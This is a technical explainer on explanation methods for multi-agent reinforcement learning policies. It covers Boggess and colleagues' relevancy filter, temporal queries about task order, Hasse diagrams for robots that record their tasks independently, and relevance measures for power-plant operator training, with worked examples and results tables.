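Boggess and colleagues measured the relevancy filter's effect by comparing an algorithm with and without it. The baseline applies Hayes and Shah's procedure to the team's joint state. For the rescue mission, it minimises a formula over all 18 digits, six for each robot. The filtered version looks up which robots, predicates and combinations of actions matter to the question before it sorts the states and minimises the formula.

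### The algorithm with and without the filter

Both versions start from the policy abstraction, a graph whose arrows represent joint actions the policy took during sampling. For a "when" question, they also use a set of actions, Aq. The steps below condense the published pseudocode, and a plus sign marks what the filter adds or replaces.

```
     Input: the graph, and the actions Aq in the question

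 1+  For each action a in Aq:
 2+      add the agents relevant to a to the set G
 3+      add the features relevant to a to the set F
 4+      add the action sets relevant to a to the list A
 5   For each state s in the graph:
 6       does some joint action leaving s contain all of Aq?
 6+      (with the filter: ... contain all of some set in A?)
 7       If yes, s is a target state. If no, s is a non-target state.
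 8   Encode the states, using every feature of every agent
 8+      (with the filter: only the features in F of the agents in G)
 9   Find a short formula that is true of the target codes
     and false of the non-target codes
10   Translate the formula into a sentence
```

Steps 1 to 4 are only lookups. Their results depend on the task, not the policy, so a well-trained team and a badly trained one get the same relevant agents, features and action sets. The policy first affects the result at step 5, through the graph.

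Step 6 of the printed pseudocode is ambiguous. It tests each joint action separately, so a state with one matching arrow and one other arrow would end up in both lists. The accompanying text gives a clearer rule: one matching joint action is enough to make a state a target. The difference matters because states in the rescue graph have about nine outgoing arrows each, and few states would have only matching ones.

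### The UAV's rescue, step by step

For the question "When does the UAV rescue the victim?", Aq contains a single action, the UAV's rescue. The domain knowledge is that a rescue takes the UAV and either ground vehicle. From this, the first four steps produce:

- G = {UAV, UGV1, UGV2}. Both ground vehicles are relevant because either can be the partner.
- F = {"detects the victim", "completes the victim"}. The four predicates about the fire and the obstacle are left out.
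- A = two permitted action sets, {UAV rescues, UGV1 rescues} and {UAV rescues, UGV2 rescues}.

The sets in A are the victim's minimal cooperating sets with each robot replaced by its rescue action. The filter removes no robots for this question, but it shortens each robot's code from six digits to two.

An invented graph shows how the two versions sort the states. In it, the UAV sometimes attempts a rescue before a partner arrives, and the attempt fails. Whenever the UAV is beside the victim with one or both ground robots, all of them attempt the rescue together at least once. The three digits in the table show whether the UAV, UGV1 and UGV2, in that order, detect the victim. The "completes" digits are all zero in these states.

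| Robots beside the victim | Code | Baseline | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | Non-target | Non-target |
| UGV2 | 001 | Non-target | Non-target |
| UGV1 | 010 | Non-target | Non-target |
| UGV1 and UGV2 | 011 | Non-target | Non-target |
| UAV | 100 | **Target** | **Non-target** |
| UAV and UGV2 | 101 | Target | Target |
| UAV and UGV1 | 110 | Target | Target |
| All three | 111 | Target | Target |

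The two versions differ only for the UAV on its own. The baseline checks for the UAV's rescue action and finds it, even though the rescue attempt fails. The filter also requires a rescue action by a ground robot, and no arrow leaving this state includes one.

Minimising the filtered codes merges 101 and 111 into `1-1`, and 110 and 111 into `11-`. These patterns can't merge further, and the formula needs both because 101 fits only the first and 110 fits only the second. The "completes" digits stay out of the formula as long as the minimiser treats codes that never occurred as don't-cares. Under the resulting formula, the UAV rescues the victim when it and at least one of UGV1 and UGV2 detect the victim. Boggess and colleagues report the same answer for their trained policy.

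By contrast, in the baseline's explanation, the UAV rescues the victim when it detects the victim and UGV1 fails to detect at least one of the fire and the obstacle. The condition on UGV1 holds unless UGV1 is beside both at the same time, so the explanation is almost equivalent to "whenever the UAV detects the victim". It also omits that the UAV needs a partner.

The invented graph suggests how such a rule could arise. If the UAV attempted rescues alone, the baseline would count nearly every state with the UAV beside the victim as a target. The remark about the fire and the obstacle could then come from the one or two remaining states, where the UAV made no attempt and UGV1 happened to be beside both the fire and the obstacle.

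### Removing features and adding partners

The filter removes irrelevant features and agents from the codes, and it adds the partners' actions to what counts as a match. One could make either change alone, and the table shows what would follow in the rescue example.

| | A match needs only the UAV's rescue | A match also needs a partner's rescue |
|---|---|---|
| **All 18 digits** | The baseline. The rule can mention the fire and omit the partner. | The target states are right, but the rule can still mention the fire. |
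| **Only the 6 relevant digits** | "The UAV rescues the victim when it detects the victim." The rule is short but omits the partner. | The full filter. |

Removing features alone would give the shortest answer, but that answer would be false. Despite its name, the filter also adds actions, which provide the information about cooperation. Boggess and colleagues tested the baseline and the full filter, so their results do not show how much each change contributes.

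Every permitted set includes the action in the question, so adding partners can change a state from target to non-target but never the reverse. A task that one robot can do alone needs no added partners. For example, if a user asks when the UAV fights the fire, the only permitted set is the UAV's own firefighting action, and the filter simply removes the other robots and tasks.

The permitted sets can also differ between agents doing the same task. In the foraging example, A3 can collect the level-3 food alone but A1 cannot. The permitted set for a question about A1 is therefore A1 and A2 loading together, while for a question about A3 it is A3 loading alone. Whoever writes the action sets has to decide whether A1 and A3 loading together counts as A1 collecting the food. A list based on minimal sets would exclude that case.

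When a question names several agents, the loop in steps 1 to 4 can add pairs that leave one of them out. For "When do the UAV and UGV1 rescue the victim?", it looks up the UAV's rescue first and adds both pairs to A, including the UAV with UGV2. A rescue by that pair would then count as a match, although UGV1 took no part in it. Boggess and colleagues state that every permitted set includes all the actions in the question, so an implementation has to discard the pairs that don't.

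### "Why not" questions

For a "why not" question, the only target is the state in the question, as in the single-robot method. The non-targets are the states where the policy does take the action. The algorithm ignores states without a matching joint action, although they would be non-targets for a "when" question.

The filter's stricter match changes which states can be compared. Suppose the UAV is alone beside the victim in the invented graph, and a user asks why it doesn't rescue the victim. The baseline counts failed attempts as rescues, so it includes this state among those where the UAV rescues the victim. The state is then both a target and a non-target, so no formula can separate the target states from the non-target states.

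With the filter, the target code is 100 and the non-target codes are 101, 110 and 111. The condition "UGV1 does not detect the victim" is not enough, because it is also true of 101. "UGV2 does not detect the victim" is not enough either, because it is also true of 110. The shortest formula needs both conditions because either robot could have been the partner, so the answer is that neither ground robot detects the victim.

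In the published example, a user asks why UGV1 and UGV2 don't remove the obstacle in a state where neither is next to it. The baseline explanation is that UGV1 does not detect the obstacle. The filtered explanation adds that UGV2 does not detect it either, which makes it longer but more useful. Someone who read only the baseline explanation might send UGV1 to the obstacle and expect the removal to begin, although UGV2 would still be missing.

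Minimisation does not explain the second condition, on UGV2, in this case. The question already names both robots, so the filter changes neither the required actions nor the states being compared. In the baseline, the condition on UGV1 was enough to separate those states, and it is still in the vocabulary after filtering. A search for the shortest formula should therefore stop at UGV1 again. Including UGV2 improves the answer, but the pseudocode does not show which step adds it.

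### "What" questions

To explain what the UAV does when it detects the victim, the baseline lists every action the UAV takes in any such state: rescuing the victim, moving and waiting. This list is true but hardly informative, since a robot can move or wait in most situations.

The filtered version needs a different kind of domain knowledge, namely which actions are relevant to the predicate in the question. The algorithm keeps only those actions and reports the most frequent one for each agent. In the example, the answer is that the UAV is most likely to rescue the victim. For the opposite condition, when a robot does not detect the victim, an answer in the paper's appendix is that the robot will most likely move.

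"Most likely" here means the most likely of the relevant actions. If rescuing is the only action relevant to detecting the victim, the answer will be "rescue" even if the UAV spends most of its time there waiting. The appendix's pseudocode also goes through the distinct joint actions that leave each state without weighting them by how often the policy took them, so an action that appears in many rare combinations could be chosen over one that the policy takes constantly in a single combination.

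Neither version minimises a formula for a "what" question, so answers are quick to compute. The number of steps is at most proportional to the product of the number of agents in the question, the number of states and the number of joint actions. For one robot, 63 states and 125 joint actions, that product is 7,875.

### What the filter saves in computation

Filtering saves much more computing time for "when" and "why not" questions, because minimisation time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, 2025) describes using knowledge about cooperation to counteract this poor scaling.

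With N agents and |𝓕| predicates for each, the baseline has N·|𝓕| Boolean variables. Boggess and colleagues give its worst-case cost as

O(3^(N·|𝓕|) / ln(N·|𝓕|)).

The O means that the cost grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. With the filter, the number of variables falls to |G|·|F|, the number of relevant agents times the number of relevant features. For the UAV's rescue, the two expressions are:

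- without the filter, 3 × 6 = 18 variables, and 3¹⁸ / ln 18 = 387,420,489 / 2.890 ≈ 134 million
- with the filter, 3 × 2 = 6 variables, and 3⁶ / ln 6 = 729 / 1.792 ≈ 407

The first is about 330,000 times the second. Growth like this can actually occur. Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, proved that some formulas with n variables have a number of prime implicants that grows at least as fast as 3ⁿ/n, and the minimiser has to find them all.

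The saving varies with the question, because some actions involve fewer robots. Applying the mission's rules to four different actions gives:

| Action in the question | Permitted action sets | Relevant robots | Variables | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UAV rescues the victim | UAV with UGV1, or UAV with UGV2 | All three | 6 | 407 |
| UGV1 rescues the victim | UGV1 with UAV | UGV1 and UAV | 4 | 58 |
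| UGV1 removes the obstacle | UGV1 with UGV2 | UGV1 and UGV2 | 4 | 58 |
| The UAV fights the fire | UAV alone | UAV | 2 | 13 |

None of these figures depends on how many other robots are on the grid. A fourth robot that cannot help with the obstacle would add six variables to the baseline and none to the filtered question. But the filter helps less when a task involves many agents. If a piece of food requires nine foragers and each has two relevant features, the filtered question has 18 variables, as many as the unfiltered rescue mission.

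### Results in three environments

Boggess and colleagues tested both versions on search-and-rescue, warehouse and level-based foraging tasks with two to 19 agents. In the warehouse task, robots with limited sight find shelves and deliver them to workstations (*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2025). The researchers ran the experiments on a laptop with a 1.4 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, and stopped any computation after an hour.

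They measured the length of an answer in "clauses". The table calls these conditions because, in the rescue example, the counts match the number of separate conditions in the sentence. The filtered answer about the UAV's rescue has two alternatives with two conditions each, and its count is 4. Each cell gives the baseline first and the filtered version second, and a dash means the baseline ran out of time.

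| Environment and agents | "When": conditions | "When": milliseconds | "Why not": conditions | "Why not": milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 | 4 / 4 | 72.4 / 1.2 | 1 / 2 | 86.8 / 0.8 |
| Search and rescue, 4 | – / 6 | over 1 hour / 31.4 | – / 3 | over 1 hour / 14.9 |
| Search and rescue, 5 | – / 10 | over 1 hour / 73.6 | – / 4 | over 1 hour / 23.4 |
| Warehouse, 2 | 4 / 4 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 4 / 2 | 2.0 / 0.4 |
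| Warehouse, 4 | 12 / 5 | 3,321.0 / 82.7 | 6 / 3 | 23.0 / 1.3 |
| Warehouse, 19 | – / 7 | over 1 hour / 3,890.6 | – / 4 | over 1 hour / 56.5 |
| Foraging, 2 | 2 / 2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 3 / 2 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Foraging, 4 | 10 / 2 | 3,598.5 / 1.4 | 8 / 2 | 3,695.0 / 1.6 |
| Foraging, 9 | – / 2 | over 1 hour / 200.2 | – / 2 | over 1 hour / 101.3 |

The strongest result is that the filtered version always finished. Its slowest answer, to a "when" question about the warehouse with 19 robots, took about 3.9 seconds. The baseline failed on both question types in four of the nine settings. Boggess and colleagues describe these as cases with more than four agents, but their figures include a timeout with four robots in search and rescue.

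That timeout shows how suddenly the baseline becomes unusable, since with three robots it answered the "when" question in less than a tenth of a second. The chart for the four-robot mission has four columns, which suggests four tasks. If each task had a "detects" and a "completes" predicate, the four robots would have 32 variables in total, and the bound would rise from 134 million to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

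Where both versions finished, their speeds differed by much less than the bounds might suggest. The filter made the three-robot "when" answer about 60 times faster, not 330,000 times. The bounds describe the worst possible formula, and a graph with 63 states produces one far from that. With two agents, the filter barely changed the time for "when" questions, and in the warehouse it added 0.1 milliseconds.

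There is less evidence about length, because only five settings can be compared. The filtered "when" answer was shorter in two of them, the warehouse and foraging with four agents each, and the same length in the other three. The filtered "why not" answer was shorter in four settings and longer in one, the question about the obstacle in the rescue mission.

In the three-robot rescue, the "when" answers are equally long because the filter replaced conditions without reducing their number. Two of the baseline's four conditions were about the fire and the obstacle, and the filter replaced them with two about the ground robots at the victim. In the two-agent settings, a likely reason is that there was little to remove, since both agents stay relevant if both can take part in a task.

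A formula can also be short because it omits something important, as the baseline's one-condition answer about the obstacle did. That answer would rank higher if answers were judged by how few conditions they contain. Finding out which answer is more useful requires a test with people, and Boggess and colleagues ran one with 116 participants.

For "what" questions, the filtered answer always contained one action because the design reports only the most frequent relevant action for each agent. The baseline listed two to six actions. Both versions answered every "what" question in less than 25 milliseconds.

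The published figures give one count and one time for each question type in each setting, so they do not show how much the results vary between questions about different tasks. The number of relevant agents, and therefore the computation needed, can differ a lot from one task to another.

### What a person has to supply

The speed of the filtered version depends on work that someone has done beforehand. For each environment, a person has to provide:

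- the feature predicates, with a phrase for each that can go into a sentence
- for each action, the relevant agents, the relevant features and the permitted action sets
- for each predicate, the relevant actions, so that the system can answer "what" questions

A program can generate much of the second item from a short statement. For example, if an engineer writes that a rescue takes the UAV and a ground vehicle, the program can generate the two permitted pairs and the list of relevant robots. To identify the relevant features, the engineer still has to decide whether each predicate matters for each action. The rescue mission has six predicates and five kinds of action (waiting, moving, rescuing, firefighting and clearing the obstacle), which makes 30 decisions. Most of the decisions for the three task actions are easy, because the predicates are named after the tasks.

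Moving and waiting are harder to filter. A robot may move toward any of the tasks or out of another robot's way, so a person can't easily rule out any predicate as irrelevant to the question "When does UGV1 move?" Keeping all six predicates for all three robots would result in the same 18 variables as the baseline. Removing some would require knowing how this particular policy chooses its moves, which is what the user is trying to find out.

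The later paper *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) reduced the first part of the work by using only predicates that record which agent has completed which task. When a robot receives a positive reward for a task, the program marks the task as completed by that robot. This assumes that agents receive positive rewards only for completing tasks, and that each agent completes at most one task at a step. A team of three robots with three tasks then needs nine digits and no hand-written test for "detects". But such a graph cannot express that a robot has reached the victim, so it could not produce the answer about the UAV's rescue.

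In the warehouse, a list of cooperation requirements may not cover everything that is relevant. Under the benchmark's rules, as Papoudakis and colleagues describe them, an agent receives a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf, and one robot can do this alone. Every other robot would therefore be irrelevant to a delivery under such a list. But the robots share narrow aisles. *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes coordination there in terms of navigation, congestion and interference, and measures interference by counting cancelled movements. Someone has to decide whether a robot that blocks an aisle is relevant to another robot's delivery. If it is, any of the other 18 robots might be relevant, and the computation could become too slow again.

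The rescue mission has a similar problem with the fire. Under the cooperation requirement, only the robot that fights the fire and the two fire predicates are relevant, although two ground robots must clear the obstacle first. Adding the obstacle predicates to the list would not fully express this dependency, because "completes the obstacle" is true only at the step when the robots finish clearing it. After that step, no predicate in the example indicates that the way is clear.

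## Filtering when the order of tasks matters or is uncertain

A user who wonders why the fire in the rescue mission is still burning needs an explanation that includes the order of the tasks, because the robots can't reach the fire until they remove the obstacle. Boggess and colleagues have addressed task order by summarizing the most likely sequence (2022), answering questions about a sequence the user proposes (2023), and developing a method for robots that act independently, where the order of some tasks is unknown (2025).

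### The most probable sequence of tasks

A person first lists the predicates that mark a completed task. The 2022 algorithm then goes through the most probable path state by state, notes which robots satisfy any of these predicates, and discards every state where none do. This reduces the path's eight states to the chart's three columns. Robots that share a task in the same column completed it together, so the chart shows which robots cooperated even though nobody supplied a cooperation requirement.

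Longer paths shrink even more. Boggess and colleagues summarized a 24-state path for five rescue robots in a chart with four columns, and a 15-state path for 19 warehouse robots in a chart with two columns. Each summary took less than a second to compute. But the charts have a row for every robot, so the warehouse chart still has 19 rows.

The chart does not show whether the mission requires an order or the policy just happens to follow it. In the rescue mission, the team has to deal with the obstacle before the fire, but it could have rescued the victim last instead of first. A co-worker who wants the fire out quickly would need to know that.

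A different kind of summary keeps only what all successful runs have in common. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati describe a policy by its landmarks, which are the facts and orderings of facts that hold in all of the policy's successful runs. If the rescue team saved the victim first in some runs and last in others, a landmark summary would keep "obstacle before fire" and leave out when the rescue happens. But landmarks depend only on the runs possible under the given policy, so if the team always saved the victim first, "victim before obstacle" would also be a landmark, even though the mission doesn't require it.

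### Asking about a different order

A user who sees a plan may prefer another one. The 2023 paper uses a rescue mission with different rules from the earlier one. In the plan the user sees, robots II and III fight the fire, then robots I and II remove the obstacle, and then robots I and III rescue the victim. The user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first and robot II then fight the fire alone.

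Boggess and colleagues write such a question as a list of tasks in order, each with the robots that should do it. Tasks that the user doesn't mention may happen at any point. The list becomes a formula in PCTL*, a logic for statements about what can happen over time and with what probability:

P>0 [ ◇( obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇ fire by II ) ]

◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means the probability must be above zero. The formula is true if the policy has some chance of reaching a moment when robots I and II finish the obstacle, followed by a moment when robot II finishes the fire alone.

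The graph of the policy also changes. Each state now records which tasks each robot has completed, using three digits per robot in the order fire, obstacle, victim. The mission starts at (000, 000, 000), moves to (000, 100, 100) after robots II and III fight the fire, and then to (010, 110, 100) after robots I and II remove the obstacle. A digit stays at one once the robot has completed the task, unlike the "completes" predicates of 2022. Each state also has a label that names only the task just completed, and the formula refers to these labels.

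A model checker, a program that searches a graph exhaustively to determine whether a formula holds, then looks for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the answer is yes, but this is a weak result because the policy might follow that path only once in a thousand runs.

A yes can also be wrong. Suppose the team sometimes fights the fire and then removes the obstacle, but ends up in a corner from which it never reaches the victim. At other times it removes the obstacle first, then fights the fire and rescues the victim. If the same robots do each task both times, the two histories lead to the same abstract state, because the digits don't record order. The graph therefore contains the path fire, obstacle, victim, which no run follows. In their proof that a yes is always right, Boggess and colleagues reason that every arrow corresponds to a sampled decision, so some run must follow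 the whole path. That doesn't follow in this example, because the arrows come from different runs.

If no path fits, the sequence may still be possible, since the graph contains only behaviour that occurred during sampling. The program therefore runs the policy again from the states with the highest scores, choosing those with the fewest samples when scores are tied. A state's score is the number of tasks in the requested sequence that the path to it has completed in the right order, or minus infinity if the path has already broken the sequence. For the request "fire by II and III, then obstacle by II", the start scores 0 and the state after the fire scores 1. The next state scores minus infinity, because robots I and II removed the obstacle together.

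In the experiments, these extra samples came from ten runs of at most 50 steps each. Boggess and colleagues say a sequence is infeasible "with high probability" if the number and length of the runs are large enough. But ten runs are not many. If each had a 5% chance of revealing the requested sequence, all ten would miss it about 60% of the time.

### Explaining one failure after another

When the sequence is still missing from the graph, the program has to explain why. In the published example, the user asks for this order:

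1. Robots I and II remove the obstacle.
2. Robot I rescues the victim.
3. Robots II and III fight the fire.

The program finds the first task that no path can complete as requested, which here is the obstacle. It collects the states in which any robots complete this task and minimises a formula that separates them from all other possible states. In the resulting formula, robots II and III have completed the fire and robots I and II have completed the obstacle. Robot II took part in both tasks, and a robot can complete only one task per step, so the fire came first. The explanation is that the robots can't remove the obstacle because they must fight the fire first.

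The program then repairs the request with as few changes as possible, by moving the fire task to the front, and checks it again. The first two tasks now succeed, but robot I cannot rescue the victim alone. Minimisation gives "robot I and robot III have completed the victim", so the second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. After this repair, the model checker finds a matching path and the loop stops. If no robot ever completed a requested task in the samples, the program reports this and removes the task from the request.

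Here the program derives the cooperation requirement from observed behaviour, so no engineer has to state that a rescue takes robots I and III. This saves work and avoids errors in the statement. But the program can't distinguish tasks that require cooperation from tasks where the policy merely uses it. If robot I could rescue the victim alone but the policy always sent robot III along, the program would produce the same sentence. Similarly, the language template uses "must" and "cannot" for order, although the only evidence is that the team always fought the fire first.

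The program strengthens this effect by treating every possible state that never occurred in the samples as a non-target. An unseen state such as "obstacle removed, fire still burning" therefore counts as evidence that the obstacle can't be removed first, even if the policy never tried that order.

Boggess and colleagues call an explanation correct if it identifies the causes of one or more failures in the request, such as an unfinished earlier task or a missing partner. A correct explanation is complete if it identifies the causes of all the failures. In the example, the sentence about the fire would be correct by itself, and adding the sentence about robot III makes the explanation complete. Completeness concerns only the user's request, so a complete explanation can leave out most of the policy.

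The proof that the method achieves both shows that the loop ends, because a request has finitely many failures and each round fixes or removes one. The proof then treats the conditions found in the loop as the causes. The guarantee therefore holds relative to the sampled graph and doesn't rule out that a "cause" only reflects what the policy usually does.

### Results on four domains

The 2023 experiments used search and rescue, foraging, the warehouse and PressurePlate, a game in which some agents stand on plates to hold doors open for the others. For each setting, the researchers timed one feasible and one infeasible request of the same length. The table gives the largest setting in each domain.

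| Environment | Agents | Tasks | States in the graph | Feasible request | Infeasible request, with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Foraging | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| PressurePlate | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

In the smallest settings, a feasible request took less than a second and an infeasible one between 2.2 and 15.5 seconds. Infeasible requests take longer because they need the extra runs and explanations. The slowest in any setting took just over two minutes, which may be too long for someone waiting in the field. Agents, tasks and failures mostly increased together, so it's unclear from these figures which adds the most time.

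The PressurePlate result is surprising given the 2022 experiments, where the unfiltered baseline ran out of time on a problem with probably 32 Boolean variables. PressurePlate has 45, from nine agents and five tasks, and the method has no relevancy filter to remove any of them. A likely reason for the difference is the treatment of missing states. When they all count as non-targets, the minimiser has only the target codes to merge, and there can't be more of those than there are states in the graph. This would save time, but the same step can make a habit look like a requirement.

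The requests can only describe a sequence. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes the method as using "restricted queries" and instead learns formulas in a full probabilistic temporal logic to describe how policies differ over time. Boggess and colleagues suggest extensions, such as requests for a set of tasks in any order, or for a sequence in which certain robots avoid certain other tasks.

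More expressive formulas can be true for uninformative reasons. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a formula that requires an agent to cross a grid to a goal, avoid holes, and, if it ever visits a square called "act", later visit one called "reset". Two paths of eight moves satisfy this formula. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other never visits "act", so the rule about resetting never applies to it. A sequence request can't be satisfied this way, because every task in it must occur.

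### Robots that keep separate records

The summaries and answers described so far require observing the whole team at every step. In the 2025 method, each robot has its own policy and records only its own tasks and rewards, without a shared clock. If robot 1 fought a fire and robot 4 rescued a victim, their records don't show which happened first. But Boggess and colleagues assume that two robots doing a task together complete it at the same moment, so the task marks a common point in their records.

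From these records, the method builds a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows show which tasks came before which. Suppose four robots return these records after an invented mission:

- Robot 1: stairs, fire
- Robot 2: stairs, obstacle, victim
- Robot 3: fire
- Robot 4: obstacle, victim

The algorithm adds one robot at a time:

1. Robot 1 gives the arrows start → stairs → fire.
2. Robot 2 joins robot 1 at the stairs and adds stairs → obstacle → victim.
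3. Robot 3 joins robot 1 at the fire. This was its first task, so the algorithm adds start → fire.
4. Robot 4 joins robot 2 at the obstacle and the victim, and the algorithm adds start → obstacle.
5. The algorithm removes any arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. The arrows start → fire and start → obstacle disappear, because both tasks come after the stairs anyway.

```
start → stairs (1, 2) → obstacle (2, 4) → victim (2, 4)
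                      ↘ fire (1, 3)
```

Robot 4's record contains nothing about the stairs, but the diagram shows that the stairs came before its rescue, because robot 2 did both. The fire is on a separate branch, so it may have come before the obstacle, after the victim, or between the two.

The 2025 definitions of correctness and completeness concern the diagram, not failures. A diagram is correct if, on every path through it, each robot has either no tasks or tasks in the same order as in its record. It is complete if, for every robot, some path contains that robot's entire record. In the example, the upper path contains the full records of robots 2 and 4, and the lower path contains those of robots 1 and 3.

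Boggess and colleagues prove that their algorithm always produces a correct and complete diagram, but each diagram covers only one run of the mission (an episode). In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative of future behaviour, but here every diagram occurred once. The number of arrows took only six different values across the diagrams, which they regard as a sign of regularity. However, two diagrams with eight arrows each can put the same tasks in opposite orders.

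With nine robots and seven tasks, the Hasse diagrams had eight nodes, one for each task and one for the start, and 7.88 arrows on average. A baseline that drew a separate graph for each robot needed 534 nodes and 525 arrows. This comparison favours the new method, because the baseline shows all the task sequences from 100 episodes and a Hasse diagram shows one. The baseline also highlights each robot's most likely sequence separately, and these sequences may not be compatible. For example, robot 1's most common task might be fighting the fire with robot 3, while robot 3 is more often somewhere else.

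Users can also filter a diagram by choosing which robots and tasks to include, such as the robots near them. This shortens the diagram but can remove information about the order of the remaining tasks. For example, if a user leaves out robot 2, no record connects the stairs to the obstacle, and their order becomes unknown. Leaving out a task can have the same effect if it was the only connection between two robots.

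### "Must" and "may"

To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 remove the obstacle?", the program first uses domain knowledge to select relevant features, as the 2022 filter does. These features are whether robots 2 and 4 remove the obstacle and whether the team has completed other tasks that may need to come first. The program then checks each diagram from many simulated episodes and lists as uncertain any task that is neither before nor after the obstacle. When it encodes the states for minimisation, it treats uncertain features as true so that it doesn't overlook a possible precondition. The final explanation uses "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones.

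Under the published template, the answer for the diagram above would be that robots 2 and 4 must both complete the obstacle, that the stairs must be checked, and that the fire *may* need to be fought. The requirement for both robots only repeats the question. The stairs requirement is informative, but it depends on robot 2 having done the stairs first in the observed runs, so "must" again describes what the policy did. The fire appears because the records don't determine its order, and an engineer who knew it was unrelated to the obstacle could have removed it at the selection step.

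A "why not" answer can be based entirely on an uncertain feature. In the paper's example, the user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, and the answer is that task B may need to be completed. The program treats B as completed in every successful case, so B's status differs from the user's situation even if C doesn't depend on B. The actual reason may be that the agents haven't arrived yet.

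For a "what" question, the program lists tasks that directly follow the one in the question as certain, and tasks whose order is unknown as possible. A task is listed as certain if it came directly afterwards in at least one diagram. In the largest foraging setting, which has nine tasks, this produced eight certain successors for one task, so the answer names every other task. "Certain" here seems to mean that the order was clear in at least one episode, not that the listed task comes next every time.

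The next table gives the sizes of the answers to "when" questions. The baseline applies Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merges the results. All its features count as certain.

| Environment | Robots | Tasks | "Must" features | "May" features | Baseline features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
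| PressurePlate | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

Both methods took less than a second in every case. In search and rescue, the answer shrank from 54 features to 11, only two of them uncertain. The figures don't show how much of this reduction comes from selecting features by domain knowledge, since the two methods also use different graphs and combine the robots' records differently. The 2022 experiments gave a cleaner comparison because they used the same algorithm with and without the filter.

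The robots shared their experience while learning these policies. When the robots were trained independently, the search-and-rescue answer had five certain and five uncertain features, compared with 45 for the baseline. Training did not converge in the largest foraging and warehouse settings, so the researchers used smaller ones.

### Why the warehouse answer has no certain features

The warehouse answer contains 153 uncertain features and no certain ones. Four robots and 19 tasks make only 76 robot-task pairs, so the count probably includes some features several times, in different alternatives of the formula. The answer is shorter than the baseline's but still unusable.

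The diagrams show why the order is uncertain. They have 20 nodes and 19 arrows, just enough to give each task one predecessor. Since one robot can make a delivery alone, no joint tasks connect the robots' records, and each robot's deliveries form a separate chain from the start node. If the robots divided the 19 tasks as evenly as possible, we would know the order of a delivery in a chain of five relative to the other four, but not relative to the remaining 14. In search and rescue, robots do many tasks together, which connects their records, so cooperation also makes the order easier to explain.

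Uncertainty is also a problem, even when the answer is short enough to read easily. For a smaller warehouse with three robots and four tasks, the answer had only two features, but both were uncertain.

A shared clock would settle the order of tasks within each episode, but it wouldn't help much. The rules in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replace each delivered shelf with a new request, chosen at random from the shelves not currently on request. A delivery can therefore trigger a request for another shelf, but that shelf varies between runs. With a clock, "shelf 7 may need to come before shelf 12" would become "shelf 7 sometimes comes before shelf 12". The word "may" covers both an order that nobody recorded and an order that doesn't matter, and a user would want to know which applies.

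An engineer with domain knowledge could state that no particular delivery is a precondition for another, and the filter would then remove every other delivery from the vocabulary. The remaining explanation would be roughly that a robot delivers a shelf when it delivers the shelf, which is short and true but useless. The published selection step instead keeps too many tasks, because it keeps any task that might be a prerequisite, and without a fixed order any delivery might be one.

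Boggess anticipated that explanations for independent robots could be long and redundant, and proposed condensing them with large language models while guarding against invented details. A language model might well reduce the 153 features to "the deliveries can happen in any order", but the user still wouldn't know when the robot makes a delivery. An answer to that would probably have to include where the robot is, which shelves are on request and whether another robot is blocking the aisle. The vocabulary consists of completed tasks, so no selection from it can include these conditions.

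## Finding what is relevant from the policy itself

An engineer can state how many robots a rescue takes, but not what makes a particular warehouse robot turn left, because that depends on what the robot has learned. The engineer can instead measure relevance, for example by changing part of the robot's situation and checking whether its action changes. Such tests can also reveal that a policy uses a feature it shouldn't.

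### Changing one variable at a time

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues developed two such measures for software that trains power-plant operators (*Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, 2008). The software recommends actions, and a human expert had written the original explanations. Each started from the variable that mattered most in the current situation, so the researchers looked for a way to identify that variable automatically.

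Both measures compare the current state s with the states s′ that differ from it only in the value of one variable X.

- Under the utility rule, the relevance of X is the largest change in expected return, max |V(s′) − V(s)|, where V(s) is the expected return from s.
- Under the policy rule, the relevance of X is the number of these states s′ in which the policy chooses a different action.

The variable with the highest score is the most relevant. In an invented example, a delivery robot with a low battery, a cheap package and a clear aisle ahead goes to recharge.

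| Change to the state | Action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recharge | 4 |
| The battery is half full | Deliver | 7 |
| The battery is full | Deliver | 9 |
| The package is valuable | Recharge | 14 |
| The aisle is blocked | Recharge | 3 |

The utility rule gives the package a score of 10, the battery 5 and the aisle 1. It therefore selects the package, although the robot would recharge no matter what it was carrying. The policy rule gives the battery a score of 2 and the others 0, so it selects the battery, which is the better answer to "Why are you recharging?"

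Elizalde and colleagues nevertheless preferred the utility rule. They compared both rules with an expert's choices in 30 power-plant states and found generally strong agreement, but the utility rule gave more specific results. One likely reason is that the policy rule often produces ties, since a yes-or-no variable can only score 0 or 1. An expert dealing with an emergency may also choose the variable with the most at stake, even if it doesn't affect the next action.

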